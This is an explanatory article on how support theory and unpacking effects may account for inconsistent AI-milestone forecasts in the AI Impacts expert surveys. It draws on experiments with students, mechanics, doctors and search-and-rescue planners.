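# Support theory and unpacking as explanations of inconsistent AI forecasts

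## Which AI forecasts are inconsistent, and how were they collected?

According to support theory, a theory from the psychology of judgment, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing the parts of an event usually raises the probability people give it, an effect known as unpacking. For example, people tend to give a higher probability to "death from cancer, heart disease or another natural cause" than to "death from natural causes", though both phrases cover the same deaths.

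Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will reach various milestones. Respondents expected the automation of all jobs to come more than sixty years after machines could do all tasks better than people. These forecasts seem inconsistent, since jobs appear to consist of tasks. Support theory is one possible explanation, but no published experiment seems to have tested it on AI researchers' forecasts, so applying it to these surveys means extrapolating from psychologists' findings with other people and other questions.

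### Coherent probabilities

A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability theory, and two of those rules matter for AI milestones.

An event cannot be more probable than an event it entails. If A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). For example, rain in Oslo tomorrow morning entails rain in Oslo tomorrow, so the chance of rain tomorrow morning cannot exceed the chance of rain tomorrow. If two events entail each other, they are the same event described in two ways and must have the same probability.

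The other rule is that the probabilities of exclusive parts must sum to the probability of the whole. Someone who gives a football team a 30% chance of winning by one goal and a 25% chance of winning by more must give it a 55% chance of winning. The rule about entailment follows from this one. If A entails B, the probability of B is the probability of A plus the probability that B happens without A, which can't be negative.

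Coherence is a weaker standard than accuracy, since a forecaster who expects no progress in AI before the year 3000 can be coherent and badly wrong. But when two forecasts break a rule of probability, they can't both be right, and this can be checked as soon as they are made. Few other checks are available that early for milestones that may be decades away.

### From probabilities to dates

The rules apply to probabilities, so applying them to the years in these surveys' headlines requires a cumulative probability curve. For each year *y*, F(*y*) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. The curve never falls, because arrival by 2040 entails arrival by 2050. Surveys usually report the 50% year, where the curve crosses one half. The rule about sums also applies, so the chance of arrival within twenty years is the chance of arrival in the first ten plus the chance in the second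 ten.

If a forecaster gives milestone A at least as high a probability as milestone B in every year, so that F_A(*y*) ≥ F_B(*y*), then A's 50% year cannot be later than B's. For example, suppose the forecaster gives A a 70% chance by 2050 and B a 50% chance by 2050. B's 50% year is 2050, and A's must be earlier because A's probability is already above 50% in 2050.

The entailment rule therefore also applies to dates. Machines that can do every task can do surgery, so machine surgery must be at least as probable by any given year as machines that can do every task, and its forecast date must be the same or earlier. A forecast that gives a part a later date than the whole containing it is incoherent. Support theory also applies to dates, because any wording that raises the judged probability of a milestone by a given year also makes its forecast date earlier.

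### Who answered, and what they answered

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016, they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The second survey, in the summer of 2022, went to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. For the third, in October 2023, the team expanded to six publication venues and offered about 20,000 people $50 each to take part, and 2,778 (15%) responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2022 and 2023 surveys together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article published in October 2025. They found that the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample,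 so the wider recruitment probably does not explain much of the change between surveys.

Response rates this low leave room for bias, which the team tried to reduce. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology, the invitations described the subject only vaguely, as the future of AI progress. The team also tested the questions on people who talked aloud while answering, to learn how they understood them. This testing makes careless drafting a less likely explanation for an inconsistency, but it doesn't rule it out.

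Two of the milestones concern machines that outdo people at everything. The surveys call the all-tasks milestone "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and define it as reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They define the all-jobs milestone, "full automation of labor" (FAOL), as the point at which, whatever the occupation, people could build machines that "carry out the task better" than human workers do, and at a lower cost. In the two later waves, both definitions included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore the parts of work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Read literally, the all-jobs milestone is if anything easier to reach, since it requires only that such machines *could* be built.

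Each respondent received a random subset of the questions, which kept the survey short and let the team compare different wordings on similar groups of people. In 2023, 1,714 respondents estimated when the all-tasks milestone would be reached, and 774 did so for the all-jobs milestone. Before answering the all-jobs question, those 774 estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and gave an estimate for that too. Each respondent also gave estimates for four narrower tasks from a list of 39, which ranged from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get it working within a year if it chose to.

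Respondents were also randomly assigned one of two formats for the timing questions, which they kept throughout. Half got fixed-probabilities questions, which asked in how many years the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half got fixed-years questions, which asked how likely the milestone was to arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. For the all-tasks milestone, the last span was 40 years instead of 50. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that this began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and that they kept it so they could compare results. Both formats produce three pairs of a year and a probability, which are three points on the respondent's cumulative probability curve. A coherent forecaster's answers would lie on the same curve in either format.

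### From three answers to one year

Three points do not make a curve, so the team fitted one to each respondent's answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards one, with two adjustable numbers that set how soon and how steeply. The fitting procedure picks the two numbers that make the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible. The aggregate forecast is then the plain average of everyone's curves, year by year:

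$$\bar F(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(y)$$

The reported date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024) examined this procedure in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, using the 2023 data. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points, and when it can't, it tends to miss the 10% or 90% answer. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, the aggregate forecast barely changed.

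The averaging is more suspect. If one respondent is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2040 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2200, their average curve jumps to 50% in 2040 and stays there until 2200. Adding a third respondent who agrees with the second moves the 50% year to 2200, although the first two haven't changed their forecasts. The all-jobs answers look a little like this. Adamczewski found that respondents' fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 fall into two big clusters, one near zero and one near one. The all-tasks answers show no such split. The 50% year for all jobs therefore roughly reflects the balance between two groups, and it's possible that few respondents had a similar year in mind.

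Even so, the gap between the two milestones was already present in the raw answers, before any curves were fitted or averaged. In 2023, the median respondent who got fixed-probabilities questions put a 50% chance of the all-tasks milestone 20 years away and a 50% chance of the all-jobs milestone 70 years away.

### The dates

The aggregate forecasts from the three published waves give the following 50% years.

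| Survey | Respondents (whole survey) | All-tasks milestone (HLMI) | All-jobs milestone (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Some of these figures differ slightly between reports. For all jobs in 2016, the original paper gives 120 years in its abstract and 122 in its main text, which would make the date 2136 or 2138. The all-tasks date from 2022 was first reported as 2059 and became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. When Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with the original method, the all-jobs date was 2110 instead of 2116. None of these differences closes the gap between the all-tasks and all-jobs dates, which is still 63 years with the 2110 figure.

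Its size depends heavily on which point of the curve one looks at. In the 2023 aggregate the all-tasks milestone reaches a 10% chance in 2027 and the all-jobs milestone in 2037, a difference of only ten years. At 80%, in Adamczewski's rerun, the dates are 2110 and 2843. The second of these is hard to take seriously as a forecast. It reflects a sizeable minority who put the automation of all jobs very far off or never, and whose near-zero probabilities hold the average down for centuries. ("Never" was a permitted answer, which the team coded as a hundred million years.)

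AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon". Its blog still listed no post with results in January 2026, and no dates from that survey appear to be public as of December 2026. A news report from November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, covers a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That survey may or may not belong to the same series. The latest available dates are therefore from 2023. They are three years old, and respondents moved one date by 13 years and another by 48 between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. The 2023 dates are more useful here as examples of how experts judge probabilities than as predictions.

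### Three inconsistencies

The table shows the best-known inconsistency. Respondents expect the automation of all jobs decades later than machines that can do all tasks, although reaching the task milestone seems to mean reaching the job milestone too. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write that they do not know what causes it.

A smaller inconsistency is that respondents have predicted later dates for some single tasks than for all tasks together. In 2023, for example, they predicted that AI would solve long-standing open problems in mathematics a few years after the date they gave for machines that can do everything.

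Last, the dates depend on the format of the question. In 2023, the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was that the all-tasks milestone had a 50% chance of being reached within 20 years, but when respondents were asked directly for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%.

Some of these forecasts break the rules of coherence more strictly than others. The two formats ask for points on the same curve, so the conflict there is clear. A single task is part of "every task" on any ordinary reading, though the survey has its own definition of "feasible" for single tasks. The comparison of jobs with tasks relies most on assumptions, namely that occupations are made of tasks and that people answered both questions under the same conditions. But only the all-tasks question included the instruction to suppose that science continues without major disruption, so someone who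 expects a fair chance of disruption could coherently give the all-jobs milestone a lower probability.

### Whose inconsistency is it?

Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people. In 2023, 774 researchers estimated when AI could do all jobs, while a separate group estimated when it could do all tasks, and nobody saw both formats. The surveys therefore show inconsistency between groups, but no individual respondent may have given conflicting forecasts.

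Because researchers were randomly assigned to one of the two questions, each group's average forecast should be close to the average the whole pool would have given. If every researcher would have given the all-jobs milestone at least as high a probability as the all-tasks milestone for every year, the average all-jobs forecast should therefore reach 50% no later than the average all-tasks forecast. It reached that point 69 years later, a gap far too large to be due to chance. At least some researchers, then, would have given inconsistent answers to the two questions. The data don't show who they are, how many there are, or what they would do if they saw both questions together. Many might notice the inconsistency and correct it.

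The single tasks are a partial exception, because many respondents dated both individual tasks and the all-tasks milestone. In 2023, each of the 39 tasks drew around 250 estimates and each respondent dated four, so roughly 2,400 people dated tasks. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 dated the all-tasks milestone, so well over a thousand must have done both. The published comparison still uses averages, but AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so anyone can look for individuals who gave a later date for one task than for all tasks.

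Grace and colleagues report that 196 participants in the 2023 survey, about 7% of the total, gave at least one incoherent set of answers, in which a milestone was less likely to have arrived by a later year than by an earlier one. The team treated these answers as errors and dropped them before the analysis. Many probably were slips, or misreadings of "by 2043" as "in 2043".

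## How does support theory turn a description into a probability?

In one experiment, a group of people estimated a 58% probability that a death in the United States had a natural cause. Other participants judged the parts of that category separately. They gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. The three parts cover the same deaths as the category, so the two figures should be equal.

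As in the AI surveys, different people judged the category and its parts, so the inconsistency is between groups. It can't be an arithmetic mistake, because nobody had to add anything up.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains results of this kind by attaching probabilities to descriptions, which it calls hypotheses. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) gives the example of an election in which "the Democratic candidate wins" and "the incumbent candidate wins" are the same outcome. Someone thinking about the incumbent may consider the advantages of office, while someone thinking about the Democrat may consider the party's polling. The two may give different probabilities without disagreeing about any fact.

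### From support to probability

Each hypothesis A has some support, written s(A), which is a number for how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging it. The person weighs the focal hypothesis, the one the question asks about, against an alternative B. If exactly one of the two must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

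If the evidence for A seems three times as strong as the evidence for B, A gets a probability of 75%. Only the ratio matters, so the unit of support is arbitrary.

The theory does not specify where support comes from. Support may reflect data, such as the homicide rate, or only an impression, according to *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997). For example, the support for "Jim is an engineering major" may depend on how closely Jim's personality matches the stereotype of an engineering student.

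The equation implies that the two sides of a two-way question get probabilities that sum to 1. Swapping the sides changes which number is on top of the fraction and leaves the total underneath alone:

$$P(A,B)+P(B,A)=\frac{s(A)+s(B)}{s(A)+s(B)}=1$$

This works only if a hypothesis has the same support whether the question asks about it or about its rival, as the theory assumes. Evidence supports this assumption fairly well. Brenner and Koehler report that when people judge one specific possibility against another, the two probabilities typically sum to 1, though later studies have found exceptions. This makes it hard to explain the natural-causes result as a bias toward whatever the question names, because that bias would also push these two-way sums above 1.

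A respondent who gives an AI milestone a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years should therefore give it a 70% chance of taking longer, if the survey asks the opposite question without changing how it describes either outcome.

### Packed and unpacked descriptions

So far, the equation allows two descriptions of one event to differ in support but gives no reason why one should have more than the other. The theory's second assumption supplies the direction. Suppose A is a packed name for "A₁ or A₂", where A₁ and A₂ can't both happen. Then:

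$$s(A)\;\le\; s(A_1 \text{ or } A_2)\;\le\; s(A_1)+s(A_2)$$

Brenner and Koehler illustrate this with a man called Joe. The packed hypothesis is that Joe will fly to Miami this year. The unpacked hypothesis is that he will fly there this year for business or for pleasure, and it should have at least as much support as the packed one. If people judge the business trip and the pleasure trip separately, their support should add up to at least as much as the support for the unpacked hypothesis.

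The first step, from the packed name to the list, is called implicit subadditivity because the packed name leaves its parts implicit. The second step, from the list to the separate parts, is called explicit subadditivity. In 1994, Tversky and Koehler assumed that a list's support equals the sum of its parts' support. Rottenstreich and Tversky weakened this in 1997 to the inequality above, because a list can also get less support than its parts do in total. This may happen because people mentally regroup the listed parts, or because they start from one part and add too little for the other.

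The natural-causes experiment can't separate the two steps because it compares the packed name directly with the separate parts. Koehler and colleagues separated the steps in an experiment with 182 Stanford undergraduates. They described fictional students and explained that each majored in exactly one of four social sciences: economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Some participants judged the probability that a student called Greg majored in economics "rather than another social science". Others judged the probability that he majored in economics rather than political science, psychology or sociology. The researchers then added up the average probabilities for the four majors, which should come to 1.

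With the packed alternative, the totals averaged 1.63 across six descriptions of students. Listing the other majors lowered the total for all six, to an average of 1.43. If the list had received the full support of its parts, the total would have fallen to 1. Listing the majors therefore removed roughly a third of the excess. That third is the implicit part, and the rest is the explicit part. The split is imprecise because only 31 participants saw the listed version.

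The way a questionnaire breaks up a question can therefore change the answer. Listing an event's possible forms within one question should raise the event's judged probability somewhat, and asking about each form separately and adding up the answers should usually raise it more.

### The side that gets the list

Unpacking adds support to whichever hypothesis it is applied to, and the focal hypothesis is only one of the two. Suppose a doctor is judging whether a patient's fever comes from an infection or from something else, and the evidence for each seems equally strong, with support of 3 against 3:

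$$\frac{3}{3+3}=50\%$$

Now suppose the question lists the kinds of infection (bacterial, viral or fungal), and this raises the support for infection to 4.5:

$$\frac{4.5}{4.5+3}=60\%$$

If the question instead says only "infection" but lists the other possible causes, such as an autoimmune disease or a reaction to a drug, the extra support goes to the alternative:

$$\frac{3}{3+4.5}=40\%$$

The probability of infection is 20 points higher with one wording than with the other, even though the doctor has learned nothing new about the patient. If the question lists the possibilities on both sides and the support for each side rises to 4.5, the probability returns to 50%.

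In support theory, more detail makes an event seem more likely only when the detail is about the focal hypothesis. People often leave out this condition when they summarise the theory, probably because most questions describe only the focal hypothesis and leave the alternative as a bare "not that". A forecasting question can easily describe the alternative in detail instead. Listing the ways a technology might arrive by 2050 should raise its judged probability and make its forecast date earlier, while listing the ways it might still be missing in 2050 should have the opposite effects.

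It isn't always obvious whether a list unpacks an event or its failure. The inequality covers parts joined by "or", but many events need several things to happen together. A rocket launch may need good weather, a working engine and an empty stretch of sea below. Bad weather, an engine fault or a stray ship would each stop it, so the parts joined by "or" belong to the failure. If reading the requirements makes people think of how each could go wrong, the list unpacks the failure and lowers the probability they give the launch, even though it looks like a description of the launch. The all-jobs milestone has the same structure, because it arrives only when machines can do every occupation.

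### The discount on the residual

When someone judges the probability of one possibility out of several, the alternative is the residual hypothesis, which packs all the others together as "not that". Packing them together reduces their total support. Koehler and colleagues measure the loss with a weight w between 0 and 1, which is the residual's support divided by the summed support of its parts. A weight of 1 means no loss, and a weight of 0.6 means that the packed alternatives get 60% of the support they would get separately.

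Suppose there are four possibilities with equal support s. Each one competes with a residual made of the other three, which has support 3ws instead of 3s. The judged probability of each is then:

$$\frac{s}{s+3ws}=\frac{1}{1+3w}$$

and the four judgments sum to:

$$\frac{4}{1+3w}$$

At w = 1, each possibility gets 25% and the total is 1, as it should be. At w = 0.6, each gets about 36% and the total is 1.43. Each possibility gets a higher probability when it is the focal one because the others are then packed into the residual.

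With n equal possibilities, the probabilities sum to n/(1+(n−1)w), so splitting an event more finely should increase the excess over 1. At the same weight of 0.6, three possibilities would sum to 1.36 and ten to 1.56. With two, the "residual" is a single possibility with nothing packed into it, so its weight is 1 if the question names it, and the total is 1. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a 2023 paper that explains subadditivity by a different route, describes the same pattern in experimental data, where the excess grows with the number of parts and averages zero for two.

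A weight of 0.6 is realistic. Brenner and Koehler told UCLA undergraduates that a university had 1,000 students, each with a single major in one of the same four social sciences. A control group divided the students among all four subjects. The other groups first divided them between one subject and "a social science other than" that subject, then split up the remainder. Economics got an average of 307 students in the control group and 413 in the group that considered it first. The averages for each subject when it came first add up to 1,367 students instead of 1,000. The weights on the four residuals ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 and averaged 0.64. Putting 0.64 into the formula gives a total of 1.37, almost exactly the observed 1.367.

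The discount also helps to explain the 73% for natural causes. People judging cancer, heart attacks or other natural causes each compare their one category with every other way to die, packed together. The discount on that residual raises each of the three figures. The packed phrase "natural causes" may also lose support, but that loss doesn't have to explain the whole gap.

A single weight treats everything in the residual alike. Brenner and Koehler replaced it with local weights, one for each part of the residual. With four possibilities, the support for "not A" becomes:

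$$s(\text{not }A)=w_B\,s(B)+w_C\,s(C)+w_D\,s(D)$$

We can estimate one of these weights from the experiment with 1,000 students. In the control group, psychology got 24.7% of the students and economics 30.7%, so psychology had 0.80 times the support of economics. When economics came first, psychology got 21.3% and economics 41.3%, a ratio of 0.52. The second ratio is about 64% of the first, so psychology counted for about 64% as much inside "a social science other than economics" as it did on equal terms in the control group.

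All twelve local weights in that experiment were below 1, as were an average of 89% across the paper's six sets of judgments. The loss is therefore spread over nearly every possibility in the residual, rather than coming from one or two that people overlook.

Local weights describe the answers people give, not how much attention they paid to each possibility. Someone judging the probability of economics may not think about sociology at all, yet still assign it a reasonable share when next asked to divide the remaining probability. The weights are therefore of limited use in explaining why a hypothesis gets less support when its components are packed together.

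### Why packing costs support

Koehler and colleagues propose two mechanisms, memory and attention. The memory mechanism is that a list may remind people of possibilities they would otherwise have missed. Someone who thinks of Miami as a holiday destination may not consider that Joe could go there for work until they read about business trips in the question. The attention mechanism is that people may already know about a possibility but give it little weight until they see it in the question.

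Forgetting probably can't explain most of the results above. In the experiments on college majors, the instructions named all four subjects at the outset, so participants needed little reminding, yet the totals still came out far above 1. If forgetting were the only mechanism, people who knew a topic thoroughly should be nearly immune. Inattention can affect them too, because even well-informed people can give too little weight to things the question doesn't name.

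Both mechanisms fit a broader claim about how people judge a residual. People seem to form a single overall impression of "something else" and ask how well the evidence fits it, rather than assess each part and add up the results. Koehler and colleagues give the example of a burglar who had a key to the building, which points to an employee. Suppose there are four suspects, all employees, and no other evidence. Each should get 25%. But someone who compares one suspect with "another employee" may find that the key fits both descriptions equally well, and answer 50%. If people do this for every suspect, the four probabilities sum to 200%. The key is evidence for each of the three other suspects but is counted only once, which is the same as giving their combined support a weight of one third.

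The focal hypothesis can also affect which evidence comes to mind. Brenner and Koehler illustrate this with the 1998 Oscar for best picture. Someone asked about *L.A. Confidential* may think that gritty crime films rarely win. That counts against *L.A. Confidential*, but it supports all the other nominees about equally, and it may distract from specific reasons to expect *Titanic* to win. This part of the account is more speculative than the equations, because the experiments measure how much support a residual loses and give only indirect evidence of what people were thinking.

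### Stronger evidence, larger totals

The size of the discount seems to depend on how strong the focal hypothesis is. Brenner and Koehler asked 186 people on a Canadian campus about the five films nominated for that Oscar. People who divided 100% among all five gave *Titanic* 56%, while those who judged *Titanic* first gave it 77%. For *The Full Monty*, an outsider, the figures were 7% and 8%. The other films had local weights of 0.35 to 0.47 as part of "not *Titanic*", but 0.70 to 1.05 as part of "not *The Full Monty*".

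A likely reason is that people look at the alternatives less carefully when they consider a strong favourite. With an outsider, they have to ask who would win instead, which makes them think of the rivals one by one. The same pattern appeared in five of the paper's six sets of judgments, including ones about the best actor award and a college basketball championship. The exception was the experiment with 1,000 students, in which no subject was a clear favourite.

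Koehler and colleagues had already proposed a simple formula for this dependence, in which β is a positive number estimated from the data:

$$w = 1-\beta\, s(A)$$

If one suspect in a detective story becomes more likely to be guilty, the others must become less likely. But a new chapter can make every suspect look more suspicious, which raises the support for all of them. If the weight w were constant, multiplying all the supports by the same number would leave the judged probabilities unchanged. If w falls as support rises, the judged probabilities all go up together, which Koehler and colleagues call the enhancement effect.

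With four equal hypotheses, the total becomes 4/(4−3βs). If βs is 0.4, the weight is 0.6 and the total is 1.43, as before. If new evidence makes every hypothesis look 50% stronger, βs rises to 0.6, the weight falls to 0.4 and the total rises to 1.82.

To test this, the researchers told 115 people which course a social science student had taken and asked for the probability that the student was in each of the four majors. To measure support, they asked a separate group to rate how closely each course was related to each major.

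| Course taken | Average relatedness to the four majors (0–10) | Sum of the four judged probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.3 | 2.18 |
| Western Civilization | 6.5 | 1.96 |
| French Literature | 2.8 | 1.61 |
| Modern Physics | 2.0 | 1.42 |

The four totals should all be 1, but they are well above 1 and rise with relatedness. If the four majors had equal support, the total for physics would correspond to a weight of about 0.6 on the residual, and the total for statistics to a weight below 0.3. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the 16 average judgments when the weight varied, compared with 0.62 when it was constant.

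Each participant in this experiment judged every combination of course and major, so the results show that individuals contradicted themselves, which the natural-causes experiment and the comparison of the AI milestones cannot show. All but 7 of the 115 participants gave totals above 1. The questions were in a mixed order and used a different first name each time, which made the contradiction hard to notice. People who saw the four questions side by side might well have corrected it.

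When asked how likely a statistics student is to major in economics, participants might have instead judged how likely an economics student is to take statistics. The researchers put this reversed question to another 35 students. If people had confused the two questions, the answers should have matched, but they differed systematically. The experiment with Greg also casts doubt on this explanation. Adding details about his summer jobs and interests raised the total from 1.48 to as much as 1.88, whereas confusion should have lowered it, because a longer description can only fit fewer students in any given major.

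Asking for the proportion of students instead of the probability for one student makes the excess smaller. In another experiment, with 170 undergraduates, the total for the statistics course was 1.87 for probabilities and 1.61 for proportions. For French literature, the totals were 1.57 and 1.11. Statistics had the larger total in both formats, so asking for proportions weakened subadditivity without removing the enhancement effect.

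The researchers also tried a murder story with four suspects, adapted from a P. D. James novel. As the story went on, the suspects' total suspiciousness rating rose by about half, and the sum of their judged probabilities of guilt rose from 1.43 to 1.81. This is very close to the worked example above, partly by luck. In this experiment, the formula with a varying weight tracked the differences between suspects better than a constant weight did, but its predictions were further from the actual answers on average. The evidence for the enhancement effect is much stronger than the evidence for this formula. Koehler and colleagues recount a similar finding from 1985, when Robinson and Hastie asked each participant about every suspect in a crime story. The judged probabilities summed to about 1.5 with no incriminating clues, 2.5 with two and 4.3 with four.

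The enhancement effect suggests that learning more about a subject won't necessarily make someone's probabilities more coherent. A clue that points to one suspect and clears the others should lower the sum of the probabilities, while clues that make every suspect look guilty raise it. Experts often know good arguments for several incompatible outcomes. An AI researcher, for example, may know strong reasons to expect a breakthrough within ten years and equally know strong reasons to expect it to take thirty. If the effect applies to such forecasts, a researcher who judged those possibilities one at a time could give probabilities that sum to well over 1, and knowing the field better could raise the sum further.

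## How large are unpacking effects, and do experts show them?

Many of the experiments described so far tested students on questions about invented people. AI researchers know far more about AI than those students knew about the people in the questions, so the researchers' answers might be more coherent. Psychologists have asked similar questions of car mechanics, auditors, doctors, search planners, options traders and political experts, and have reported some form of subadditivity in every group. The effect tends to be large when people estimate each part separately, and small when they think about the parts and then judge the whole.

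### Cars that won't start

The oldest of these experiments predates support theory by 16 years. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012) gave people a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. This one had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches. A separate group did the same with a pruned tree, from which the experimenters had removed three of the named branches.

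People shown the pruned tree should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems", but they moved only some. On average, people attributed 22% of failures to something other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine when the tree grouped those other causes together, and 44% when it listed them.

The experienced mechanics among the participants raised their figure for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. People who weren't mechanics did considerably worse. Mechanics know that cars have ignition systems, but many still gave ignition faults too little weight when the diagram left them out.

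Everyone was dividing up 100 cases, so nobody's total could exceed 100%. The cases that people failed to move went to the branches still on the page. Asking for frequencies also weakens subadditivity, so the same trees might have produced a larger effect if the experimenters had asked about one particular car.

People might have a good reason to neglect the causes that a fault tree leaves out. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for this neglect. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure which branch a fault belongs to, and count an ignition fault under "engine" (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, which would make a missing branch weak evidence that the cause is rare (credibility). If the credibility explanation is right, the mechanics drew a sensible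 conclusion from a misleading diagram. An AI researcher could likewise assume that whoever wrote a survey question had some reason for mentioning the occupations they did.

### Auditors and doctors

Auditors judge how likely it is that something is wrong with a company's accounts as part of their job. In one experiment, experienced auditors from large international accounting firms read about a client. Unpacking one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing more than doubled the likelihood they assigned to it.

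In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues asked 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half got a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told the doctors that she had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%.

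The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave the same set of possibilities 69%, counting the three extra diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above". Most of the additional 19 points came from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that the longer list may have reminded doctors of diagnoses or drawn more attention to them. Attention seems likelier for appendicitis, because pain in that part of the abdomen is its best-known symptom and doctors would probably have remembered it anyway.

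Their next experiment was closer to a forecast. They described a 67-year-old retired farmer, in hospital after a heart attack, to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, so different people judged each outcome, as in most comparisons of AI milestones.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
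| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

The last two rows alone add up to a 124% chance that the farmer survives the first year. With only about 13 physicians per outcome, the total is imprecise, but its whole 95% confidence interval (134% to 194%) is well above 100%. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to think that the one they were given was especially likely.

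These four outcomes are consecutive periods of time, like those in a survey about when a technology will arrive. It's hard to forget that a patient might die between one and ten years from now, so the result suggests a lapse of attention more than of memory. The total is almost identical to the 163% that Stanford undergraduates gave to four college majors in the experiment with Greg. The two questions are too different to show that expertise makes no difference, but these physicians' medical knowledge clearly didn't make their probabilities coherent.

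The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Among 149 final-year medical students in Toronto, one group put the farmer's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and the other put his chance of dying during it at 21%. These sum to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts when neither outcome combines several possibilities.

Lists can also change what people decide to do. Another 148 medical students in Toronto read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. For half, the description ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the other half, the sentence also named four more serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second. None of the students gave a probability for any diagnosis, so reading the longer list was enough to change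 their recommendations. Some may have taken the longer list as a hint from the experimenters, although both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

All these medical experiments compared groups. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) briefly describes a 2003 study by Cahan and colleagues that instead counted how many individual physicians gave subadditive estimates. When estimating the probabilities of several causes of one patient's chest pain, 65% of the physicians did.

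### A hunter lost in the woods

Hill's own experiment, with search and rescue planners, tested whether experts contradict themselves. When someone goes missing in the wilderness in North America, a planning team marks out a search area, divides it into segments and gives each segment a probability of containing the lost person. The team also gives a probability to a residual hypothesis, the "rest of the world", which covers everywhere outside the area. This probability matters because the team usually sends nobody there until it has grown. According to Hill, searches most often fail to find someone in reasonable time because the person had left the search area and the planners were too slow to extend it.

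Hill recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference. They had planned an average of 26 searches each, and all had formal training in judging the probability that a missing person is in a given area. Unlike most experts in this literature, they had practised the task the experimenter gave them. The case was a fictional deer hunter who had disappeared in a Nova Scotia forest. Each planner looked at a map and judged the probability that the hunter was inside a 29-square-kilometre search area, and the probability that he was outside it. Half the planners then judged five segments of the area one at a time, while the rest judged five routes he could have taken out of it. Finally, everyone judged the inside and outside probabilities again.

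The planners who judged segments had put the chance that he was in the search area at 82%, but their figures for its segments added up to 107%, even without any chance that he had left. Those who judged routes had put the chance that he was outside at 19%, but their figures for the five routes added up to 72%. The average of about 14% per route doesn't look high on its own. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total than the whole.

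The planners' second judgments of the whole differed little from their first. Those who had judged segments raised the probability of "inside" from 81% to 85%, and those who had judged routes raised the probability of "outside" from 19% to 22%. The two groups' changes differed by more than chance would readily explain, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised the probability of the hypothesis they had unpacked.

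This experiment bears on whether AI researchers would correct their forecasts if they saw both questions. The planners who considered the routes had just given them probabilities totaling 72%, and then put the chance that the hunter was outside at 22%. They could have reconciled the two figures, but on average they didn't. However, nobody showed them the sum of their answers, and seeing "72%" written down would probably have made it harder to answer 22%.

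Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, studied a related error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a more general event that contains it. Experts committed it both when different people judged the two events and when the same people judged both. Asking one person both questions therefore doesn't guarantee coherent answers, even from an expert.

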